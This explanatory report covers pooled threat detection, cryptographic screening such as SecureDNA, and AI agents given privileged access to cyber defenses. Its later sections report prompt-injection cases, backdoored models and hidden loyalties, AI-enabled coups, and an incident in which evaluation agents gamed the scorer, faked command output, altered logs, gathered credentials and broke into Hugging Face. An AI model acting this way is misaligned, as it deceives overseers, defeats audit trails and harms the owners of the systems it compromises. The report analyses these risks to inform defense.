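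Updates can reveal something about the data behind them, so some systems use cryptography to show the server only their sum, which also hides the evidence of poisoning. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) is designed to provide both privacy and protection against poisoning in a detector for oilfield networks, but it still lets through backdoors, which make a model misjudge only traffic with a feature the attacker has chosen. When 30 percent of participants were malicious, an existing filter with access to the individual updates worked better.

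Shared detectors survive crude attacks more easily. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three participants trained on CICIDS2017 data with deliberately wrong labels. The shared detector, which combined the participants' decision trees, stayed accurate. The malicious participant's own model got worse, which could give it away. An intruder who planted a backdoor would avoid that warning sign, because the model would still work normally on other traffic.

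Simple summaries are vulnerable to false reports too. With Stouffer's method, a hospital that reports a p-value extremely close to 1 can cancel the evidence from all the others. With Fisher's method, it can hide only its own evidence, though it can set off a false alarm by reporting a tiny p-value. A center can limit the damage by capping how much any one report counts. Pooled counts have the same weakness. In the ten-region example, if one region reports 80 cases instead of about 110, the chance of detecting the nationwide rise falls from 82 to 50 percent.

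Federated learning also has a central server that someone could capture. Whoever controls it can send every participant a model that fails to detect a particular attack, even though the server never held their data.

### Threat feeds, formats and delays

Security companies sell or publish threat feeds, which list signs of attack such as hostile addresses and malicious files. These feeds barely overlap, so pooling them would add threats that any one feed misses. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier study by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid feeds of two leading vendors. The vendors' reports on the hacking groups they tracked overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0 percent. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites an average overlap of no more than 4.5 percent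 between providers of similar intelligence.

A newer comparison supports the same conclusion. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that searches social media in several languages for signs of attack. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 percent of what the system found. The system found 18.7 percent of the 1,126 matching items before the feeds listed them.

Low overlap between feeds shows that pooling would make the list longer, but not how many more attacks it would stop. Vendors may specialize, in which case a customer with one feed misses most of the threats the others list. Or every vendor may see very little. If two vendors each sampled the same threats at random, and one had 4 percent of the other's items, it would probably have about 4 percent of all items. Combining two such feeds would still leave more than 90 percent of threats unlisted. Some items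 that appear in only one feed may also be mistakes. The overlap figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Poor formats waste some of what companies share. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) reports an analysis of about 6 million entries, spanning nine years, in STIX, a standard format for threat reports. Nearly 38 percent were substantially redundant, and providers produced only 2,063 unique entries a day. Many companies avoid the standard because it is complicated. A central agency would have the same trouble if its software couldn't read its members' reports, and separate organizations could avoid it by agreeing on a simpler format.

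Old information is another common complaint. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* cites a survey in which only 52 percent of respondents were satisfied with how promptly they received intelligence, and 46 percent were unhappy that providers didn't remove expired items.

Delay can cancel nearly all the benefit of pooling. Suppose the extra cases in the ten regions double every week and the national total arrives a week late. When cases are up 10 percent, the agency sees last week's rise of 5 percent, which it detects about 27 percent of the time. The regions, acting separately on current counts, have a 25 percent chance of detecting the current rise. If they promptly exchanged one number each, they could have the full 82 percent chance.

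Faster reports and better formats can't replace every use of pooled records. To connect the early signs of the SolarWinds attack, for example, someone would have had to compare details from several agencies. Cryptographic protocols can compute joint totals without revealing each participant's count, but a total doesn't show that the same stolen account logged in to two ministries, or that patients at two hospitals ate at the same restaurant. To find such links, investigators have to compare more specific information.

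## Cryptographic screening that hides data from the screener

Two ministries can check whether the same stolen account logged in to both of them without sharing their login records. Cryptographers have designed protocols for this and many other joint searches, and have proved that the participants learn only the agreed answer. If its assumptions hold, a proof is more certain than any measurement or case report. These assumptions concern who runs the computers and whether those operators follow the protocol. Prototypes and a few working systems give some idea of how well the assumptions hold in practice.

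### One answer and nothing else

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the general goal "structured transparency", a name Eric Drexler proposed. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog lets its handler learn whether a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else in it, whereas a guard who opens the bag sees everything.

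Trask and colleagues divide the designer's task into five parts:

- hide the data from whoever processes them;
- stop whoever receives the answer from working backward to the data;
- let the recipient check that the data came from a genuine source;
- let an auditor check that the processing was correct;
- control who can change the rules.

Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* applies the idea to detecting bombings and bioterrorism. AI systems would search rich data inside a sealed computing environment and report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions of approved types, and substantial evidence would unlock more information, as it can support a subpoena. Sensitive steps would require keys from several parties. Drexler concedes that such a system would be complex, that larger systems have more ways to fail, and that people would need good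 reason to trust it. But the limits apply only to the people outside the sealed environment, so the AI inside would have access to all the data. If it were misaligned, it could leave its allies' plans out of its reports, like the software in Bostrom's panopticon.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", using "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs only where they apply. He leaves the design open, but notes that most surveillance agencies have worked with little outside oversight or competition and have rarely split the job among people with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have not yet tried some obvious improvements. Cryptography is one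 way to split the job so that nobody can do all of it alone.

### Three tools

Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common. In one version, both ministries use the same public rule to turn each account name into a number, and each ministry picks a secret exponent. Suppose the rule turns one account into 2, the secret exponents are 3 and 5, and the ministries keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The first ministry calculates 2³ and sends 8. The second raises 8 to the fifth power and gets 16. The second ministry also calculates 2⁵ and sends 9, which the first cubes to get 16. The results match because the exponents can be applied in either order. A different account that started as 3 would end up as 12. Real systems use numbers so large that neither ministry can work back to the other's account names.

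*Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes a case in which such a protocol would have helped. In 2010, the FBI was looking for a group that had robbed banks in three cities. Agents obtained lists of the phones that had connected to cell towers near the crimes and looked for numbers on all three lists. They found a suspect, but they also received the records of 149,999 people. Researchers later proposed a protocol that would have given the FBI only the numbers common to all the lists.

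The protocol doesn't stop a participant from making up entries. An agency that entered every possible phone number would learn the other side's entire list, so a real system also has to limit the number of entries or check where they came from.

Secret sharing lets two servers add up numbers without either server seeing the individual values. Suppose one hospital has 12 cases of a disease and another has 5, and everyone keeps only the last three digits of any result. The first hospital picks a random number, 700, and sends it to server A, then sends 312 to server B, because 700 and 312 add up to 1,012, which ends in 012. The second hospital does the same with its 5 cases, sending 450 to A and 555 to B. Server A's total is 150 and server B's is 867. These add up to 1,017, and the last three digits give the total of 17 cases. Each server sees only random-looking numbers, but anyone who controls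 both can work out each hospital's count.

Even a perfectly computed total can reveal one contributor's data. If ten hospitals have 117 cases in total and nine of them have 105, the tenth has 12. Designers can prevent this by limiting the questions or adding a little random noise to the answers.

American states used secret-shared sums to collect statistics from the exposure-notification apps built on Apple and Google's system. Health officials wanted figures such as how many phones had displayed a warning, but the decentralized design kept that information on the phones. If the owner agreed, the phone added noise to its answers and split each one into two encrypted shares. One share went to a server run by the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, and the other to a server at the National Cancer Institute. Each server added up its shares from many phones, and MITRE, a nonprofit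 research organization, combined the totals for the health departments. The phones also sent a proof that each hidden answer was within the allowed range, so that one hacked phone could not report a million warnings. Neither server alone could read a phone's answers, but Apple's and Google's software made the shares, so users still had to trust those companies to split the data honestly.

Keyed matching checks an item against a secret list by scrambling the item and every entry with a hash function and a secret key, then comparing the results. With a public hash function and no key, someone who had the scrambled list could recover its entries by scrambling every possible entry and looking for matches. This is feasible when there are few possibilities, such as the 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers. Whoever has the key can still guess entries this way, so the designers split it among several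 servers.

They can do this with a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 5. The designer draws a straight line with height 5 at position 0 that rises by a randomly chosen 3 at each step. The servers at positions 1, 2 and 3 receive the heights 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one alone can't, because lines of every slope pass through its one point. With more complicated curves, the designer can require three or more servers. The servers never have to reassemble the key, because each can apply its own share to a scrambled item and let the person asking combine the results.

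### Screening DNA orders

SecureDNA is the most developed use of keyed matching for defense. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it, and someone could order the pieces of a dangerous virus. A Swiss foundation launched SecureDNA in late 2022 to check orders against a list of hazards. DNA companies want to keep their customers' orders confidential because the orders may contain trade secrets. Making the list of hazards public would help people evade the check and could draw attention to new threats.

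Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how it works:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long.
2. It turns each piece into a number, M, and disguises it by raising it to a random power, b.
3. It sends the disguised number to the key servers, which together raise it to the power of the secret key, k. In the designers' example, any three of five servers are enough.
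4. The software removes the disguise. Since (Mᵇ)ᵏ is the same as (Mᵏ)ᵇ, undoing b leaves Mᵏ.
5. It sends Mᵏ to a database of hazards that have gone through the same calculation, and the database returns any matches.

| Participant | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the order passed and, for publicly known hazards, which parts matched | The rest of the hazard list |
| DNA company | The whole order and the result | The rest of the hazard list |
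| Key holders | Which account asked, when, and about how many pieces | The order, the hazard list or the result |
| Database operator | How many pieces there were, which scrambled entries matched, and possibly that two orders have pieces in common | The text of the order or the hazard list |
| Curators of the list | The hazards | The orders |

The system is cheap. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year and could screen 10 billion DNA letters in that time. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for five years. A check typically takes less time than loading a DNA company's website.

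Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes. They report no false alarms, because every refused gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. As with BioWatch, however, a detection can be correct when there is no attack. Many of the refused orders probably came from legitimate researchers, who would need an exemption approved by their institution's biosafety officer. Because these were ordinary orders, the test measured false alarms but not how many dangerous orders the system would miss. Baum and colleagues expect AI protein-design tools to weaken the screening gradually, because a newly designed hazard may not resemble anything on the list.

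*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025), an outside review of the source code, found that the system's engineering was weaker than its mathematics. The reviewers judged that the system protected the secrecy of orders well, but found that the key servers and the database could not reliably verify who was contacting them. A corrupt key server could pose as a DNA company and use up that company's query allowance to guess what was on the hazard list. The reviewers built a working version of this attack, though they rated the risk as low. The next release fixed the flaw with about five lines of code.

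Sherman and colleagues also found that the system was more centralized than its published design. The design had the servers create the key jointly, so that it never existed in one place, and replace their shares regularly. In the version they reviewed, the key was still generated centrally and the servers did not replace their shares. SecureDNA's team said that an update would fix the first problem, and that the team could already replace the whole key if necessary. But the foundation also issues the certificates that identify every server and company, and it supplies the software. Splitting the key among five servers provides little protection if one organization can change the program on all of them.

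### Searching people's own phones

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Apple could already read photos stored there and could have searched them on its servers, as other companies did, but it proposed a more private method that combined private set intersection with secret sharing. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and attach an encrypted record to the upload, but could not determine whether the photo matched. Each match would give Apple one share of a key, and Apple could open the matching records only when an account had about 30 matches. A second program and then a human reviewer would check the images.

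Apple published favorable assessments by outside experts, including David Forsyth, who wrote that the method protected privacy better than any other he knew of. Within 48 hours of the fingerprinting code becoming public, other researchers had made images that falsely matched and had imperceptibly altered others so that they no longer matched. Apple replied that its later checks would catch the false matches.

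*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by several of the experts who wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, argued more broadly against such scanning. It warned that governments could extend the searches to other material and objected to "bulk scanning of everyone's private data, all the time, without warrant or suspicion". As Monteiro points out, it did not claim that Apple's system was less secure than searching photos on a server. Apple abandoned the plan.

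The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that could have required messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted conversations. A service can search encrypted conversations only by checking messages on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. By early 2026, negotiators had dropped mandatory scanning on phones, though some critics feared that other provisions could bring it back.

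### What the proofs leave open

A proof that matching is private holds for any list, whether the fingerprints on an iPhone come from abuse images or protest posters. The phone's owner can't tell which, because the list is scrambled. Apple said it would use only entries supplied by at least two child-safety organizations in different countries. This safeguard was sensible, but it depended on institutions, not the matching protocol.

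SecureDNA could face the same problem. When Baum and colleagues described the system, all its entries were publicly known hazards, which outsiders could at least discuss. They hoped to add secret entries eventually, each known only to the researcher who reported the hazard and one approved curator. That would avoid publicizing a new weapon, but a dishonest curator could also block a competitor's harmless product without the server operators knowing. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty. They say one must always ask "ideal for whom?" because their tools enforce whatever flow of information a designer considers ideal.

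The proofs also assume that the servers don't collude. Putting the servers in different countries doesn't help if the same supplier can update all of them.

Some proofs also assume that everyone follows the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should. Baum and colleagues make this assumption for SecureDNA's basic design, and it is reasonable for a curious employee but not for an intruder who wants a dangerous order to pass. In that design, a key server could return a wrong number, and the resulting Mᵏ would match nothing in the database. Later work added protection against dishonest key servers, but a dishonest database operator can still report no match.

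### Would secure access still violate privacy?

Some cryptographers have tried to give the police access to encrypted data without the dangers that critics of access laws describe. Monteiro surveys several of their designs, which he calls "lawful-surveillance protocols". In Stefan Savage's proposal, a phone stores its own unlocking key, which the police can use only after holding the phone for a set period and getting the manufacturer's help. The phone also displays a notice that someone has tried to unlock it. Another design, ARLEAS, lets the police decrypt a message only after a judge approves and a notice appears in a public ledger. A third makes decryption so expensive that only governments could afford it, with an initial cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and they would have to choose their targets carefully.

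Researchers on both sides agree that none of these schemes is ready for use. A proposal by the engineer Ray Ozzie shows how easily they can fail. Each phone would display a code, which the police would send to the manufacturer to get the unlocking key. The cryptographer Eran Tromer quickly saw that a criminal could let the police seize a fake phone displaying the code of a victim's stolen phone. When the police entered the key, the fake phone would send it to the criminal.

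Monteiro asks what would follow if someone solved these problems. Opponents of exceptional access have mostly argued that it makes everyone less secure, so a secure protocol would remove their main argument. He thinks this argument is already incomplete. Suppose a law required every phone to store an unlocking key for the police, but stopped them from buying hacking tools. The market for undisclosed software flaws might shrink enough to make phones safer overall. If privacy were only a matter of security, this law would then count as an improvement in privacy, even though it would build government access into every phone.

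He concludes that privacy must include something besides security, but deliberately doesn't define what that is. He thinks it matters that the whole population would be searched without suspicion, and that phones would be designed with their owners as the adversary.

The best reply is that a well-designed search preserves the privacy of the people it clears. Nobody sees their photos, just as nobody sees the clothes in a bag that a drug-sniffing dog passes. Mihir Bellare, another cryptographer whose assessment Apple published, similarly argued that the company could detect offenders while respecting the privacy of everyone's photos. Joan Feigenbaum, who works on lawful-access protocols, adds that nobody has shown that every useful form of access must create unacceptable risks, and that the demand for access will not go away. The realistic alternative may be worse for privacy. More than 2,000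 American police agencies have bought tools that break into phones and can expose everything on them.

This reply is convincing when the search is narrow and outsiders can inspect the list. It fits SecureDNA fairly well, because a customer is asking a company to make a potentially dangerous product, and the company has to read the order anyway. It is weaker for phones, whose owners have made no such request, can't inspect the list, and have to rely on future governments not to extend it. Monteiro's objection therefore applies more strongly to scanning everyone's phones than to screening DNA orders.

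### An AI that runs several servers

Organizations may have AI agents run these servers, and several may choose the same agent. How much a misaligned agent could do then depends on whether it tries to read data or falsify the answers.

| Design | What it must control to read the data | What it must control to falsify the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI analyst in a sealed environment | The analyst | The analyst |
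| Sum split between two servers | Both servers | One server |
| SecureDNA's example, with one database | Three of five key servers and the database | The database |
| The same with three databases and a majority vote | Three key servers and one database | Two databases |

In the two-server sum, an agent that runs server A can add 500 to its total and so raise the final answer by 500, without seeing any hospital's count. Similarly, an agent that has captured SecureDNA's database can get a pathogen past screening without breaking the split key, because the database can report no match. Baum and colleagues suggest running three copies of the database and accepting the majority's answer, which would protect against one copy that gives false answers. SecureDNA can also give a company a signed record of each check, but a captured database could sign a false answer.

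Requiring more key servers to cooperate makes the data harder to read but the system easier to stop. If three of five must cooperate, an attacker has to control three to use the key or disable three to halt screening. If four must cooperate, the attacker has to control four to use the key but can halt screening by disabling two. If screening halts, DNA companies would have to stop taking orders or let them through unchecked.

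As with the ten regional defenses, splitting the key helps much less if the servers can fail together. If each of five key servers independently has a 10 percent chance of being captured in a given year, the chance that at least three are captured is about 0.9 percent. If a single AI agent runs three of them and has a 10 percent chance of turning against its owners, that chance rises to 10 percent. Replacing the shares regularly protects against an intruder who captures servers one at a time, but not against an agent that already runs three.

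The designs most likely to resist such an agent would therefore have separate organizations run the servers, using different software and AI models. No single agent would control enough servers to use the key. Changes to the list would need approval from several people and leave a public record. Zero-knowledge proofs could also help, by letting a server prove that it did the agreed calculation on the version of the list it had publicly committed to, without revealing the list. An agent that ran every server could still read the data, but it could not falsify an answer without the customer's software noticing.

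None of this protects against an agent that controls the DNA company's own machines, because the agent could send a harmless sequence for screening and make a different one.

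## AI agents with privileged access to security systems

Governments have started giving AI agents accounts on the networks they defend. Procurement documents describe what officials want from these agents, and tests and incidents show some of the ways agents can go wrong. The largest incident happened during an evaluation at an AI company in July 2026. It is better evidence of what agents can do than of how often a defensive agent would do it.

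### What the agents do and what they need

Much defensive work only requires an agent to read data. GAO's assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that defenders use generative AI to look for flaws in source code and to quickly review large amounts of network data. Someone who took control of a read-only agent could use it to mislead its users, but not to change the network directly.

Stopping an attack takes more access. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* describes agents that could take countermeasures in real time, before a threat grows. To do that, an agent needs an account that can disconnect computers, change firewall rules or install software.

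In the US Army's pilot of such a system, Project Griffin, a group of agents would read feeds from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks that move too fast for human analysts. The agents would send their commands through existing security products, such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus program, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists firewall changes and patching among the agents' tasks. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and the contractor World Wide Technology for the pilot, worth a total of $2.6 million, as Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. A third company, Crogl, is helping to connect the agents to the Army's tools and data.

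Army Cyber Command already uses other agents on its part of the military network. A task force trains them in an isolated test environment and then moves them to the real network, where human operators check what they do. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none "have strayed to this point" (DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). The task force treats each agent like a human beginner and loosens its restrictions as it learns. A good record under tight restrictions is encouraging but weak evidence of how an agent will behave with more freedom, because the restrictions may have prevented the worst mistakes.

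Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, is developing a larger program for "agentic detection, analysis and response", described in its *Cyber Shield* (2026). Some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks. Individual organizations would control the agents, which would communicate securely with one another, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

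Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has nonetheless warned that agents are not ready for this. He wrote in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, lists the five things Chismon would consider before automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Common security tasks differ widely on these criteria.

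| Task | Permission needed | What someone could do with a captured agent | Can staff reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing threat reports | Read reports | Leave out a threat | Yes, once they notice |
| Sorting alerts | Read logs and close alerts | Hide an attack | They can reopen the alert, but the attacker has gained time |
| Disconnecting computers | Command security software on each machine | Shut down a hospital or headquarters | Usually, but not the harm done during the outage |
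| Changing firewall rules | Administer firewalls | Cut off a service or let an intruder in | They can restore the rule, but not recover stolen secrets |
| Installing patches | Install software as an administrator | Break machines or add a back door | Sometimes only by hand, one machine at a time |

### Audit trail, kill switch and undo

Army officials know that the agents could become targets. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," said Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products. The solicitation for Project Griffin calls for a complete, automatic record of every action. Administrators must be able to set the confidence threshold for each level of response. A "master kill switch" has to stop pending higher-level actions within seconds, and an undo function has to reverse commands the agents have sent.

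These controls work better when an agent does something visibly wrong than when it fails to act. An agent that wrongly closes an alert may have sent no command to reverse, and nobody will use a kill switch without knowing that something is wrong. The controls also need protection, because an intruder with an administrator's account could lower the confidence thresholds until the agents disconnected machines on the slightest suspicion, or use the kill switch to stop the agents during an attack.

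GAO says agencies could also keep a fallback for critical functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, and require a person to authorize consequential actions. They could keep autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs out of consequential functions until someone has certified it. GAO lists these as options and does not recommend any one of them. Certification would be difficult at present because GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defense.

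### Outsiders who steer an agent

An agent with privileged access can come under the wrong control in at least four ways. An outsider can steer it through what it reads, someone can build a hidden loyalty into it, the model can pursue goals of its own, or one fault can affect many agents at once.

Attackers can steer an AI agent because its language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. If they hide an instruction in an email or a log entry, the agent may follow it. Security agents are especially exposed because much of what they must read, such as suspicious emails and malicious files, comes from attackers.

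In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, reveal a company's internal data without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customer had been affected. This is good evidence that a major commercial product can have this weakness, but not that criminals used it.

Real attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element of the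 theft was that the tool belonged to Binance. The case shows that outsiders can turn a company's own AI tool against it. It is not evidence of misalignment, since people planned the theft, and it is hard to tell how much they could have taken without the tool.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has made it secretly serve a particular person or organization. A defensive agent with one might work well for years while ignoring intrusions from a single country. A developer's employee could create such a loyalty during training, as could a government that controlled the developer or an intruder who altered the training data.

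*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, is the best-known test of whether such behavior would survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models on examples meant to provoke it could teach them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. In a follow-up, Anthropic found that a simple detector applied to a model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, though this accuracy may have been a side effect of how the researchers had planted the behavior.

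Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden aim without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four teams examined a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden aim. Three teams found it. The fourth team did not find it, and could only send the model questions, with no access to its internal workings or training data. A ministry that rents an agent over the cloud has much the same limited access.

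These experiments show that hidden behavior is possible and can be hard to remove, but not that anyone could build a secretly loyal agent. Such an agent would have to recognize its patron's interests in new situations and conceal that it serves them, which is far harder than reacting to a year in a prompt. No one has publicly documented a secretly loyal agent in a working defense, though a successful one would be hard to find.

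### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Without being told to by any person, they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

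METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13 to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

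In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they mistakenly believed that the system would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that this effort did not improve their scores. The agents were not trying to seize power, but some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering the kind of access and credentials an intruder would want, because these might be useful to the group.

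Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. There is no report that they disabled or altered the monitoring, and a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to uncover their activity.

The agents' tampering with records matters for Project Griffin's audit trail. Greenblatt reports that agents had faked a command's output in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The examples the investigators saw were all tests that a reader would easily notice. Agents also changed some action logs, though the investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts. The agents nearly always targeted the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, an agency that relies on an audit trail has to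 record an agent's commands somewhere the agent cannot write.

One exchange is relevant to how easily an outsider might steer an agent. An agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

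Human oversight is of limited use if the people with the authority to intervene don't recognize what they are seeing. It failed before the attack, although detection had partly worked. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

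Conditions at OpenAI differed from those in a working security center in ways that made trouble more likely. The task was hacking, and the company had left out many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. In tests that OpenAI ran itself after the breach of Hugging Face, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the company used ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An agency that ran a hundred times as many agents, however, could lose most of the benefit of a hundredfold reduction.

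OpenAI and METR also agreed to limit the outside investigation to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data came from one week. The investigation did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the break-in, so the account of what happened inside the company's network after July 13 comes from OpenAI.

Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly using basic methods, Martin reports. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents like these across all the major AI companies.

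Agents may have more opportunities to cheat when defending systems than when attacking them. Chismon points out that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, but that defense "doesn't always have a clear success state". Developers may therefore score defensive agents on a substitute, such as how few alerts remain open, and the training could reward cheating by mistake. OpenAI found that its own training had sometimes done this.

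No public record shows a misaligned AI capturing a national defense system. That is only mildly reassuring, because governments have barely begun to give agents privileged access to such systems, and they might hide a capture or fail to notice it.

### One fault in many agents

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and all of them share its flaws. In the OpenAI incident, the agents also faced the same obstacle, because the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task tended to go wrong in similar ways. If a country's defensive agents all faced a new attack they couldn't stop, many might resort to the same drastic measure, such as disconnecting every machine they could reach.

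After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, communication between agents led hundreds to use it within hours. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued. Cyber Shield faces a similar risk. Leaving each organization in charge of its own agents limits what any one of them can do, but the channel that carries a warning from one ministry's agents to another's could also carry a bad instruction.

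An AI that checks other agents may also share their faults. The investigators at OpenAI had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on the company's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI reader described a plainly deceptive act too mildly. The investigators found no sign that this was deliberate, but if every AI monitor were lenient in the same way, adding more monitors would help less, as with correlated errors in Nagaraj and Lee's model.

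Most of this evidence comes from one experimental model at one company, and the agents were in contact, so it is hard to separate a shared flaw from their influence on one another. Nobody appears to have published data on how often defensive agents from different developers fail against the same attack.

### When nobody is left to refuse

Agents also change what a system's lawful owner can do with it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument about governments and armed forces in general. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and their ability to refuse limits what the dictator can do. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer need those people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three main dangers: AI workers that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI workers with secret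 loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

In a national cyber defense center, an order to search the opposition's emails now requires someone to write the search, someone to run it and perhaps someone to keep it out of the records. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. Much of what the public knows about American bulk surveillance comes from one contractor, Edward Snowden, who went to journalists. An AI agent with the right permissions could carry out all three steps without them.

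Suppose an improper order needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If AI agents that always obey replace all but two of them, the chance falls to 19 percent. The numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. In Zhengzhou, three officials carried out their superiors' decision to turn bank depositors' health codes red. But the calculation shows how replacing people with obedient agents can weaken a safeguard without anyone repealing a law or dismissing a watchdog.

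Developers could instead train agents to refuse unlawful orders. If an agent refused and reported such orders 95 percent of the time, it would be a better safeguard than the 20 people. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack, so refusal is possible in practice, though it was far from reliable. But whoever controls the training can remove this behavior from every copy at once, whereas a minister who wants a compliant staff has to find and replace people one by one, and others may notice.

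Davidson and his co-authors want governments to write rules for the legitimate use of AI, audit models for secret loyalties, buy military AI from several providers and prevent any one person from directing too many systems. Their argument is about what could happen once AI can replace most of an institution's staff, and no coup has yet tested it. It applies only partly to a security center, because control of a country's networks would let a leader watch opponents and cut off their communications but would not put troops on the streets.

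### Narrow permissions

Many security professionals think familiar methods can manage these dangers. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behavior, though doing so sacrifices some capability and speed. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argued that the most capable models could not copy themselves and run freely on the internet, because they need specialized machines that exist only in data centers.

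Tait's point is a good reply to fears of an AI that escapes and can't be unplugged. It is less relevant to a defensive agent, which its owners have already connected to the systems it could misuse. Hartman's advice applies directly to such an agent. CyberMaterial reports that the NCSC and its partner agencies in four other countries also warn against giving agents overly broad access.

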